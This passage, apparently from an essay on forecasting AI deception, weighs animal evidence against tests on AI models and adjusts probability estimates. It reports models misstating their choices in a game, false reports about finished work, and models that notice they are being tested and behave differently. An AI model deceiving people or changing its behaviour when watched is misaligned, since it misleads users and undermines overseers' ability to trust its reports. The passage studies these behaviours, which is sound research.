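The four lineages are also not a random sample, because people judge an animal clever partly by behaviours such as deception. In a hypothetical group of 20 equally competent lineages, 10 deceive flexibly. Researchers notice 80 per cent of the deceivers, because deception is striking, but only 20 per cent of the others. Their list of clever lineages therefore has eight deceivers out of ten, which makes the rate of deception look like 80 per cent when it is really 50.

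If the forecaster's four lineages came from a list like this, the calculation has to account for deceivers being four times as likely to be listed. If we still assume at the start that every true frequency is equally likely, four out of four now gives an estimated frequency of about 0.72 instead of 0.83, and the forecast falls from 0.67 to 0.61. In the extreme case, where people call a lineage clever only after seeing it deceive, four out of four was certain from the start and the forecast stays at 0.50.

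The bias is probably somewhere in between. Corvids and apes have also done well on tests that have nothing to do with deception, so they would have been on the list anyway. Reader and colleagues' comparison of 62 primate species is less prone to this bias because they did not select the species for cleverness. Ideally, researchers would choose lineages by their scores on other tests and only then look for deception.

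The forecaster also needs to know how often less clever animals deceive. Drongos and *Portia* spiders mislead others flexibly, and even simple robots can evolve deceptive signals. If most lineages deceive when they have something to gain, finding deception in every clever lineage is only weak evidence that it comes with intelligence. Deception that widespread would still be a reason to expect it from AI, but from weak systems as well as strong ones.

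### Why measurements on AI models should count for more

Evidence from tests on AI models doesn't depend on whether AI belongs in the same class as animals. The tests also measure the kinds of deception that matter to people who use AI, such as false reports about finished work, and let researchers change one condition at a time. By late 2026, there are enough of these tests to outweigh most of the evidence from animals.

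To see why, we can treat the forecast of 0.67 as if it came from six earlier observations, four of them of systems that could deceive. Taylor and Bergen found that all 18 of their models misstated their choices in at least some versions of a game. If each model counted as a separate observation of a system that could deceive, the forecast would rise to (4 + 18) / (6 + 18), or 0.92. Starting from 0.58 instead of 0.67 would give 0.90, so the doubt about cuttlefish would change the forecast by about two percentage points instead of about eight.

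That calculation gives the models too much weight, because some of the false messages were probably mistakes and the models are related to one another. If the 18 models counted as only five independent cases, the two forecasts would be 0.82 and 0.77. The animal evidence would then matter more, but the measurements would still have moved the first forecast by 15 points and the second by 19, compared with 17 and 8 for the animal evidence.

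An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise with crows. This makes propensity harder to measure than ability. A model that successfully misleads someone during a test is clearly able to, but one that behaves honestly may just have noticed the test. We also can't infer how often an AI model will deceive from the number of animal lineages that do.

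The propensity to deceive varies enormously between models and tasks, as the *DECEPEVAL* results showed. To estimate how often a new model will deceive, a forecaster should start with recent results for the most closely related models on similar tasks, and allow a wide margin of error if the developer has changed what the training rewards.
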